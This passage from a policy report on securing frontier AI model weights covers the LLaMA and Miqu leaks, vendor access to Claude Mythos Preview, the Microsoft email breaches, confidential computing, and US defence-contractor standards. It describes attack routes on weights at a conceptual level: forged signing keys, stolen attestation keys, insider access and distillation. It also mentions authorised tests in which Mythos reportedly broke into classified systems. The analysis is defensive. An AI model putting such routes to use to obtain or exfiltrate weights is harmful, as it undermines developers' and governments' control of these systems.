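Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files. An employee who secretly gave a copy to a foreign intelligence service would leave no such evidence, so these cases don't show how often weights leak from partners unnoticed. A public leak also helps a state less than a secret theft, because everyone else gets the model too. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wrote that Miqu had quickly become one of the best open models, if not the best, so the leak may have raised the open-weight baseline.

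### Three ways to give a partner access

A partner can use a model without receiving its weights, so not every partnership creates a new holder.

| Kind of access | Where the weights are | Does it create a new holder? | Can the developer end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an interface | On the developer's servers | No | Yes, by cutting off the customer |
| Through a host's locked environment | On the host's servers, where customers can't copy them | Yes, if the host's staff could get a usable copy | Usually, with the host's cooperation |
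| Delivered weights | On a customer's or government's computers | Yes | Only if the recipient cooperates |

With an interface, the customer sends questions and gets answers. Anthropic seems to have used this method for Project Glasswing, in which selected companies used Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that about 200 organisations had joined by late May 2026, and that the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Charging by the token suggests that customers sent queries to somebody else's servers rather than running their own copies of the model.

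A developer can withdraw this kind of access, whereas Meta had no comparable way to switch off LLaMA. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models for all its customers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

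The second kind of access is harder to classify. A cloud host may run the model on its own machines and show customers only the answers. If the weights stay encrypted except inside the chips that run the model, and only the developer controls the keys, someone who copies the host's files gets nothing usable. If the host's administrators can read the weights, the host is as much a holder as the developer. This difference matters because states can breach even a large host, as they did Microsoft in 2023 and 2024.

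OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon may belong in this category. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI will provide its models for classified work only through the cloud. OpenAI will keep control of its safety measures, and its own security-cleared staff will stay involved. It won't put models on "edge devices" (machines outside the data centre, such as drones). OpenAI presented this as a safeguard against autonomous weapons, but it also keeps the weights off equipment that an enemy could capture. These terms don't specify who runs the servers, so it is unclear whether the agreement creates a new holder of the weights.

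### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has also delivered weights to a government site. In January 2025 it announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

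Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, where it also served the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI confirmed in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it had deployed its reasoning models there.

This made Los Alamos a new holder, but not necessarily the least secure one. Vox reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Staff use the model from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT, so most of them probably don't need access to the weights. The laboratory's copy may well be harder to steal than the copies OpenAI uses to serve customers online.

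A classified network isn't necessarily secure, though. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the National Security Agency, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. International Business Times UK reported that this happened in authorised tests. Warner's remark is second-hand and doesn't show that anyone tested Los Alamos.

Isolation also prevents OpenAI from monitoring or disabling the model over the internet, and updating it presumably requires another delivery. By September 2026, the best open-weight models were probably well ahead of even GPT-5, which OpenAI released after o3, so a thief would have gained little general ability from stealing o3. The laboratory planned to open two more AI supercomputers that summer, and a newer closed model on either would be a much better target.

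### Claude Mythos Preview and the vendor

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models, since the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person who knew about the matter.

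One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group used information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model online. Hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

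None of these reports says that the group obtained the weights. They describe people using the model, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. On the public evidence, this was unauthorised access rather than weight theft, so it isn't a third case alongside LLaMA and Miqu.

The route is still a concern. CBS News reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, and the group got in through one of them, not through the large companies Anthropic had named as early users. A list of official customers can therefore omit some of the places where people can access a model. If a vendor also has a copy of the weights, a contractor there might be able to steal them. The group had been using Mythos regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic could cut off an intruder who had only interface access, but would first have to notice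 the intrusion.

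## State breaches of a cloud host: Microsoft in 2023 and 2024

Cloud companies run AI models on their servers for developers, so a state might steal a model from its host without attacking its developer. State-backed hackers broke into Microsoft, one of the largest cloud hosts, twice in 2023, and the second attack continued into 2024. They stole email, but nobody has reported that they took AI weights.

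### Storm-0558 and the signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, links the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the fullest public account. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

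When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's system issues a token, a sort of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so the email service can check that it is genuine. Storm-0558 had obtained a 2016 signing key and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that it also worked for organisations' accounts. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

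Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys, so this one still worked in 2023.

State Department staff discovered the intrusion with an alert they had built on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a software crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had taken the key.

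The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other hosts had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept records where it could of the passes it issued, which helped it recognise forged ones, and Amazon gave each customer separate keys.

Google rebuilt its login system after hackers broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009, and it has linked at least one entity behind Storm-0558 to the group responsible for that breach. This doesn't show that the hackers switched to Microsoft because Google had become harder to breach, since the State Department's email was at Microsoft and they couldn't have gotten the same data from another host. Attackers seeking a model's weights may have a choice of targets, because several hosts may have copies of the same model.

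Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group first compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a smaller company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group used the device to enter the network. Microsoft suspects this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but it has no specific evidence. The Board warned that smaller companies may have weaker security and that attackers may use them to enter the large companies that buy them. A state's easiest route to a model's weights could therefore begin at an acquired company that holds no weights.

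### Midnight Blizzard and the test account

Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that another group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard and identifies as Russian state-sponsored, had broken into its corporate email. In late November, the group had guessed the password of an old test account and used that account's permissions to read the email of senior leaders and staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments. The group was initially looking for information about itself. Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January, at least six weeks after it began.

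Microsoft said in January that it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' environments, source code or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosted. The update neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier statement about AI systems.

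Some of the stolen emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The hackers were using these to try to enter customers' systems, so the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued *ED 24-02* (2024), which ordered affected federal agencies to reset theirs. A breach of a host's company email can therefore put its customers at risk even if its data centres remain secure. If a developer had emailed Microsoft the login details for the storage that held its weights, the hackers might have found them.

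Microsoft had announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, at the start of the same November. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, was encouraged by the company's response and described in *Cyber Safety Review Board* a significant effort to fix old systems and improve basic security. Microsoft may well have been a harder target in 2026 than in 2023.

### From email to weights

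Microsoft was already hosting OpenAI's models during both intrusions, and no theft of weights has been reported, which is somewhat reassuring. But Microsoft didn't have the logs to trace the theft of its own signing key, so it might not be able to trace the theft of a model either. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considered it unresolved whether Storm-0558 had taken other keys or sensitive data.

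Weights should also be harder to steal than email. A host designs its email service to let people read their messages from anywhere, whereas almost nobody needs to download a closed model, and the host would be more likely to notice such a large file leaving its network. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a state can get into a large host, but much weaker evidence that it could steal a model from one.

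### Who hosts the leading models

Microsoft is now one of several companies that distribute the leading models. OpenAI said in an announcement for Amazon's 2026 re:Invent conference that developers could use GPT-6 Astra and its other frontier models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. OpenAI also offers Astra through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models expired in April 2026, and KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* reports that Google agreed to offer them too.

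Anthropic sells Claude through the same three clouds. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google. Those two companies also supply it with computing power, as does SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's computing power under terms that run into 2029.

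Under these arrangements, the cloud company doesn't always have the weights, since it could pass customers' questions on to the developer's servers. The last column below is an inference from what the companies have said about each service.

| Company | What it does for OpenAI and Anthropic | Does it store weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Sells both companies' models and supplies Anthropic with computing power | Very probably, since OpenAI describes its models as running on Bedrock |
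| Microsoft | Sells both companies' models and has a computing deal with Anthropic | Probably OpenAI's, less clear for Anthropic's |
| Google | Sells Anthropic's models, has announced sales of OpenAI's, and supplies computing power to both | Probably Anthropic's, as well as its own Gemini |
| SpaceXAI | Supplies Anthropic with computing power | Unclear |
| Snowflake, a data company | Offers GPT-6 Astra in a private preview | Unclear |

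Snowflake says Astra is available within its "secure Snowflake perimeter", but doesn't say whether it has its own copy or uses another company's. SpaceXAI may matter more, because if Anthropic runs Claude in SpaceXAI's data centres, they contain weights worth a state's effort to steal, even if SpaceXAI's own models aren't.

Hosts also distribute some of the models that developers restrict most. Amazon's approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI plans to add the stronger GPT-6.2 Cyber. Restricting who can use such a model limits misuse but doesn't reduce the number of places a state could steal it from.

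### Who can reach the weights

OpenAI's announcement about Bedrock covers products, discounts and engineering support, but not which Amazon employees, if any, could copy the weights. Anthropic does warn investors that states or insiders could gain unauthorised access to information about its models, and that somebody might get a job at the company under a false identity to do so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Somebody could also do this at a host, where Anthropic doesn't do the hiring.

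Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that provide its computing power. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams. Habryka took this to include teams at the companies that host its weights, and thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand them.

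The dispute was largely about who counts as one of the sophisticated or state-compromised insiders that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes. Habryka's best guess was that Anthropic counted a host's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders. He also guessed that Anthropic thought a host could hardly steal the weights without getting caught. He considered this definition an extreme stretch, though not wholly inconsistent.

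If that guess is right, it matters for state espionage as well as corporate espionage. An engineer at a cloud company who secretly worked for a foreign state would count as a state-compromised insider, whom Anthropic did not promise to stop. The risk of getting caught would also deter such a spy less than it would deter Amazon or Google, which would lose a major customer and face lawsuits if caught. Anthropic's newer policy keeps the ASL-3 protections, so it is still unclear how they apply to hosts.

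His central claim is the weakest-developer argument applied to copies of a single model. The claim holds only if the host's staff, or someone who breaks into the host, can get a usable copy.

### When competitors share a host

A single break-in at Amazon might expose both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and one at Google might expose Gemini as well. The holders' failures are therefore not independent. In the model described earlier in this report, a shared weakness mattered most when each holder was otherwise secure. It matters even more to a state that wants several AI models for their different strengths.

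Storm-0558 used a single key to open accounts at 22 organisations. A host can limit this kind of damage by separating its customers, for example by giving each its own keys, so that a thief who steals one key gets only that customer's data. An intruder who controls the host's central systems might still reach many customers.

Sharing a host also changes whose security needs to improve. If Microsoft were the easiest place to steal either OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights, neither developer could do much by securing its own offices, but one improvement at Microsoft would protect both. In June 2023, for instance, Microsoft cancelled the stolen key and corrected the flaw across its systems, which shut Storm-0558 out of every affected organisation. The group almost immediately began sending phishing messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

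A large host can also protect a small developer's weights better than the developer could. Suppose a small company that runs its own servers has a 40% chance of losing its weights to a particular state. If it moves them to a host where the chance is 10%, and the state has an independent 10% chance of stealing them through the company's employees' access, the overall risk falls to 19%.

The same host can make a better-protected developer less safe. If a large developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights from its own servers, and it gives copies to three hosts that each have a 10% chance of losing them, the chance of at least one loss rises to 34.4%. Both calculations treat the break-ins as independent and use invented numbers. The large developer's risk rises because it keeps its own servers and adds the hosts' copies, whereas the small company uses the host in place of its weak servers.

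Developers may not know which host is safest. The Board found that cloud companies don't always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers don't need to act. Microsoft's customers also had a mistaken explanation for six months of how the company had lost its key. A state that has spent years studying these companies might know more about their weaknesses than the developers who use them.

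Even a developer that knew which host was least secure might be slow to leave. Anthropic would risk a large share of its sales by withdrawing from Amazon or Google, and it also needs their computing power. But it agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, which should give it some influence over how Amazon protects Anthropic's models.

### Keeping weights encrypted at the host

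Developers can reduce their dependence on a host's honesty and competence through confidential computing, which uses special features of computer chips to hide data from the owner of the machine. For model weights, a typical arrangement would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the host and keeps the decryption key.
2. The host starts the software that runs the model in a protected area of its chips. The chips encrypt or block off the memory this software uses, so the host's administrators can't read it.
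3. The chips calculate a digital fingerprint of the software and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into them. This proof of what is running is known as attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key to the protected area.
5. The software decrypts the weights there and answers customers' questions.

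The host still owns the machines and can switch them off, but it never has a usable copy of the model. If this arrangement worked perfectly, the host would no longer be a holder that a thief could steal the weights from. In practice, the arrangement would stop some attacks much better than others.

| Attack | Does confidential computing stop it? |
|---|---|
| Copying the stored weights from the host | Yes, unless the thief also gets the key |
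| Reading the machine's memory with an administrator's login | Yes, unless the chips have a flaw |
| Replacing the approved software with an altered version | Yes, if the fingerprint covers the altered part |
| Exploiting a flaw in the approved software | No |
| Tampering physically with the chips | Not reliably |
| Stealing the key or an unencrypted copy from the developer | No |
| Distilling the model by asking it questions | No |

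A spy with an ordinary administrator's job at the host would find theft much harder. Physical tampering is a more serious problem because the chips are in the host's buildings and must hold the weights in readable form while the model runs. Somebody with unlimited time and the right equipment might extract them. Guards and locked rooms can help prevent this, but the host usually provides them, so the developer still has to trust it to some extent.

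Attestation also depends on signing keys, as Microsoft's email service did. Storm-0558 had the key that signed the service's passes, so it could forge them. Similarly, a state that obtained a manufacturer's attestation keys might be able to make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and the developer's server would then send that computer the decryption key. If several hosts used the same kind of chip, this might work at all of them, and attestation would have replaced a weakness shared by one host's customers with one shared by the whole industry.

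Some of the Board's recommendations for cloud logins would also help protect model weights. It advised hosts to store signing keys in isolated systems, replace them often and automatically, limit what each key can open, and log every access to the keys. But limiting each key to one customer or host helps less with weights than with email, because all copies of a model are identical and a thief needs only one.

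The leaders from industry, government and civil society consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for work on AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Both were listed as work still to be done, which suggests that developers can't yet rely on them against the strongest states.

Even imperfect protection could greatly reduce the risk of theft for a developer with several hosts. If it cut the chance of theft from 10% to 1% at each of the three hosts in the example above, the large developer's overall risk would fall from 34.4% to 12.7%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the developer's own servers, so its own security would again make a substantial difference. Cutting the risk there to 1% as well would lower the total to 3.9%.

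Developers have a stronger reason than email providers to prevent a first theft. Once Microsoft had cancelled the signing key, Storm-0558 couldn't use it to read later messages, but a thief who had already decrypted a model's weights could keep using them after the developer cancelled the stolen decryption key.

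## A common standard in practice: US defence contractors

A thief can steal parts of an American weapon design from suppliers' computers without breaking into the Pentagon. The Pentagon has tried for about ten years to hold those suppliers to one set of security rules. Its experience is a useful test of whether a common standard can fix a weakest-holder problem, although defence suppliers differ from AI developers in several ways.

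### Two thefts from suppliers

In July 2016 a hacker got into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering subcontractor with about 50 employees. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, didn't learn of the intrusion until November. iTnews reports that the hacker stole 30 gigabytes of documents on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft and Australian navy ships.

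Mitchell Clarke, who worked on the case for the directorate, described it at a conference in October 2017. One employee ran all the company's computer systems, and the company used default logins such as "admin" and "guest", according to Technology Decisions' *'Alf' stole 30 GB of sensitive military data*. None of the documents were classified, but US export restrictions on military technology covered some of them. Clarke said one diagram of a ship was so detailed that a viewer could zoom in on the captain's chair, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*.

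The attribution is weak. Investigators believed the attacker was a state or an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled group that stays inside a network for a long time. But National Law Review reported that the directorate hadn't identified the hacker and hadn't ruled out a foreign state. The hacker used China Chopper, a tool that is popular with Chinese hackers but can also be used by people elsewhere.

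The other theft was about 20 times as large. In January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes from a company working for the US Naval Undersea Warfare Center, according to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*. The files included secret plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that American submarines would carry, part of a project called Sea Dragon. The hackers also got information on submarine communications and cryptographic systems, according to The Maritime Executive (2018).

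American officials blamed the Chinese government, and Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) names the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency. This attribution is more definite than the Australian one, but it relies on anonymous officials. They didn't name the company either, so outsiders can't tell how large or careless it was.

Both thefts fit the idea that a state can get military secrets from a supplier's ordinary office network. The Australian case fits particularly well because a company with one IT employee had data on an aircraft that much larger companies build. But neither case demonstrates target substitution, since there is no public evidence that the hackers had tried a better-protected holder first.

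### Rules that relied on the companies' word

The Pentagon protects this kind of information mainly through its contracts. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* describes the main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires contractors to provide adequate security, report cyber incidents, preserve images of affected systems and pass these duties on to certain subcontractors.

Adequate security generally means meeting NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, for protecting "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not classified. The list includes rules on who can use a system, how the company monitors it and what happens after a break-in. Companies with less sensitive contract information have to meet only 15 basic requirements. These include limiting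 access to authorised users, which a company that left "admin" and "guest" logins in place would struggle to do.

The Pentagon has required the 110 controls since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The US Navy theft therefore happened about two years after the Pentagon adopted a common standard. According to Defense News (2018), a Navy spokesman confirmed that companies had to notify the government of such incidents. Nobody has said publicly whether the contractor was meeting the other requirements.

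Many contractors weren't. They mostly assessed themselves, and in 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that they didn't consistently implement the controls.

On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million in a settlement. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the companies allegedly claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing that they hadn't met the security requirements. For much of that time they allegedly had no proper security plans and submitted inaccurate assessments. They also allegedly stored sensitive documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the government's standard. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, self-assessment hid serious gaps for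 almost seven years.

The government relied on the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly submit false claims for government money. It didn't allege that anybody had stolen data from the companies. This approach resembles the standard of due care that Varian recommends for weakest-link systems, but under his standard a negligent participant pays only when the system fails. A penalty for breaking the rules may suit weight security better, because a developer may never discover that a state has copied its model.

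### What certification was supposed to add

In its defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mostly checks whether companies meet requirements that already applied to them. After contractors complained about its complexity and cost, the Pentagon simplified it to these levels:

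| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company itself |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

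Only the 24 extra requirements at Level 3 specifically address advanced persistent threats, the kind of attacker officials suspected in both thefts. A contractor could meet every Level 2 requirement and still be an easy target for a state. A common standard raises the least secure holder to that standard, which helps only if the standard is high enough to protect against the attacker.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme over three years. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, brought mainly self-assessments into new contracts. Phase 2 was due on 10 November 2026 and would have made outside assessments much more common at Level 2. Phase 3 would have added government assessments at Level 3.

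It was never clear that the scheme had enough assessors. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small. By December 2025 the scheme's accreditation body had authorised 92 assessment firms, and 633 people had qualified as assessors. If a quarter of the companies (a share chosen only for illustration) had needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessment firm would have had to complete about 180 a year, or one every two days.

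GAO criticised the Pentagon for having no documented plan for such a shortage. Pentagon officials thought they could waive the assessments where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the scheme. A waiver helps a thief most when it goes to a company that couldn't have passed the assessment.

Pentagon staff also needed training, since they decide which level each contract needs. Officials running the scheme wanted about 113,000 people, 70% of the relevant staff, to take an introductory course within a year of the scheme's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had taken it.

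### The pause of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 four months before it was due to begin. It announced the decision in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucratic burdens, especially for small businesses.

National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that the contract clause and the 110 requirements still apply despite the suspension, and that the Pentagon will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government assessments. But officials can no longer require an outside assessment at Level 2 or a government certification at Level 3 in new contracts, and they must remove those requirements from existing ones. Most contractors are therefore back under much the same system that the Inspector General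 found inadequate in 2019.

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source of the figure | Cost to one company | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's estimate for the simplified scheme | $4,042 to $117,768 | The assessment, depending on its type |
| A quote to a five-person company | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass Level 2 |
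| The Small Business Administration, a US government agency | Up to about $600,000 | Compliance generally |

MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie described the quote, which his company SmartCert had received, at a congressional hearing on 18 November. The quote works out at almost $40,000 per employee. GovCon Wire reports the Small Business Administration's figure and its estimate that the scheme affects more than 100,000 small businesses.

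Some of these costs come from the existing contract clause rather than from certification. If a company already works under the clause and has to spend $100,000 on fixes before it can pass, it should have made those fixes anyway. An outside assessor makes it harder to put them off. Part of the objection to CMMC may therefore be to rules that small companies had accepted in their contracts but couldn't afford to follow.

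The Pentagon set up a task force and asked contractors for their views. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses and that more than half supported the pause. The respondents chose to reply, and many would save money if the scheme ended, so the responses don't reliably measure industry opinion. Davies also criticised the scheme for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. A company that passes an inspection can become insecure a month later and keep its certificate for almost three years.

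By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force at the November hearing. Even so, most respondents to Redspin's annual survey already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports. But Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and companies interested in certification were probably more likely to answer.

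### Whether thefts have fallen

There seems to be no public evidence that the rules have reduced thefts. GAO's 2026 audit gives no figures on this and no count of the companies that have passed. The Pentagon developed measures of what the scheme achieved, as GAO had recommended in 2021, but the audit reports no results from them.

The Pentagon itself doesn't seem to know how well the controls work. Its questions to contractors, listed by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), included which controls worked best in practice and whether self-assessments improved security at all. By then, contractors had been subject to the 110 controls for about ten years. US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that states were still targeting defence companies, but this doesn't show whether the attacks were succeeding more or less often.

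Better records might not show how well CMMC works. A company that installs proper monitoring will discover intrusions it would previously have missed, so the number of known thefts could rise while security improves. Researchers would also have trouble comparing the periods before and after CMMC, because the Pentagon suspended outside assessments before they became widespread. CMMC is therefore much better evidence about how hard a common standard is to introduce than about how well one works.

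### Far fewer organisations to inspect

An AI standard would avoid some of CMMC's worst problems because it would apply to few organisations. If 99% of 200,000 contractors met a standard, 2,000 would still fall short, and a thief would only have to find one of them with something worth taking. By mid-November 2026, only three AI developers clearly had closed models worth stealing for their general ability. Even with their cloud hosts and other partners, there might be only a few dozen holders. A government team could inspect them all more often than once every three years.

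The inspectors would need rarer skills, however. A CMMC assessor at Level 2 checks a fixed list of fairly ordinary controls, while someone inspecting a frontier developer would have to judge whether its defences could withstand a leading intelligence agency. Most of the people who can do that probably work for such agencies already.

A $200,000 assessment could ruin a company with five employees, but a leading AI developer could easily afford it. AI developers are more likely to object, as Google does, that strong security slows innovation. The experience with CMMC is little help in judging that objection, because CMMC's critics mostly complained about money and paperwork.

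Delay could be a bigger problem for AI than it was for defence. The Pentagon first required the 110 controls in 2016 and still had no general system of outside checks in November 2026. The scheme also still uses the 2020 revision of the controls, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. Fighter aircraft stay in service for decades, so a standard that arrives ten years late can still protect something valuable. A frontier AI model can lose most of its advantage within months, so a standard that took as long would come too late for dozens of generations of models.

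### Fragments and whole models

A defence supplier usually holds only part of a design. The Australian company had documents on the F-35, but nobody could build the aircraft from them. But a thief who steals a full set of weights has the whole model, whether the weights came from the developer or its smallest partner.

This makes partial compliance more useful in defence. Suppose ten suppliers each hold a different tenth of a design, and a state attacks each of them with an independent 20% chance of success. On average, it gets 20% of the design. If nine suppliers cut their risk to 2% and the tenth does nothing, the average falls to 3.8%.

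Now suppose that ten holders each have a complete copy of the same model. If the state has a 20% chance of stealing it from each holder, it has an 89% chance of getting the model from at least one of them. If nine holders cut their risk to 2% but one careless holder stays at 20%, the state's chance falls to 33%, which is a large improvement but still a substantial risk. If the state can mount only one operation and knows which holder is weakest, the nine holders' improvements don't lower its chance, which stays at 20%.

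The contrast is only partial. The Maritime Executive reports that the US Navy data could count as classified when viewed as a whole, although it was on an unclassified network. A thief who collects enough fragments can learn things that no single document reveals. Some suppliers also need more than a fragment to do their work. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a small manufacturer in Georgia, told the November hearing that her company can't neatly divide or redact its engineering drawings because specialists such as heat-treatment firms need the details.

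Fragments also make it harder to switch targets. A state that wants the Sea Dragon plans can steal them only from an organisation that holds those files. Someone stealing model weights has more choice, because one developer's model may be nearly as good as another's.

### What a buyer can refuse

The Pentagon's main power over its suppliers is that it can refuse them contracts. This works well as a security measure because most of the secrets come from the government or from work it pays for. A company that fails the assessment and loses the contract never receives the drawings, so one fewer company holds them.

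If the Pentagon refused to buy from an insecure AI developer, the weights would still be on the developer's servers, because the developer trains the model itself. No single buyer has much control over the leading developers, since they sell to businesses and consumers all over the world. Amazon and Google may have more influence over Anthropic, because so many of its sales go through them. But they also earn money from those sales, so they aren't neutral enforcers. A common standard for AI would probably need a law or an agreement behind it, not just a purchasing rule.

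Even a dominant buyer can't always use its power. The Pentagon needs its suppliers, and Giddens warned that if the specialist firms can't meet the requirements, the supply chain could lose essential manufacturing skills. The Pentagon had the legal right to insist on Phase 2 but suspended it, partly because it wanted weapons sooner. A government that believed it was in an AI race might relax a security standard for a similar reason, particularly if a leading developer was about to fail.

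### Giving fewer companies the secret

The most promising suggestion at the November hearing was to reduce the number of companies that need strong security. Inconsistent labelling can lead a company to protect a whole package of data when only a little of it is sensitive. Lattie said the Pentagon's task force had also concluded that clearer labels could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He wanted to keep the standard high but apply it only to sensitive information.

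Lattie and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces, where suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them on their own systems. The Pentagon's small-business office has been testing one, which had 75 participants in July 2025. A small company wouldn't need to build its own defences against a foreign intelligence service if the files stayed on the workspace's well-protected servers. But the workspace would become a tempting target, much like a cloud host that several AI developers share.

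This remedy works better for AI than for defence. Giddens pointed out that a machine shop still needs some printed drawings on the factory floor. Most customers of an AI model need only its answers, so a developer can serve them through an interface without giving them the weights.

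## Two proposed common standards: SL3 and SL5

A law or agreement covering every holder of frontier weights would have to specify what they must do. Two detailed proposals appeared in 2026. RAND's is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and a company could carry it out within a year. The other, from a non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, is meant to stop the best intelligence agencies, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

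RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security requirements, called controls, that cover 31 attack methods RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects companies to phase in the controls over six to twelve months.

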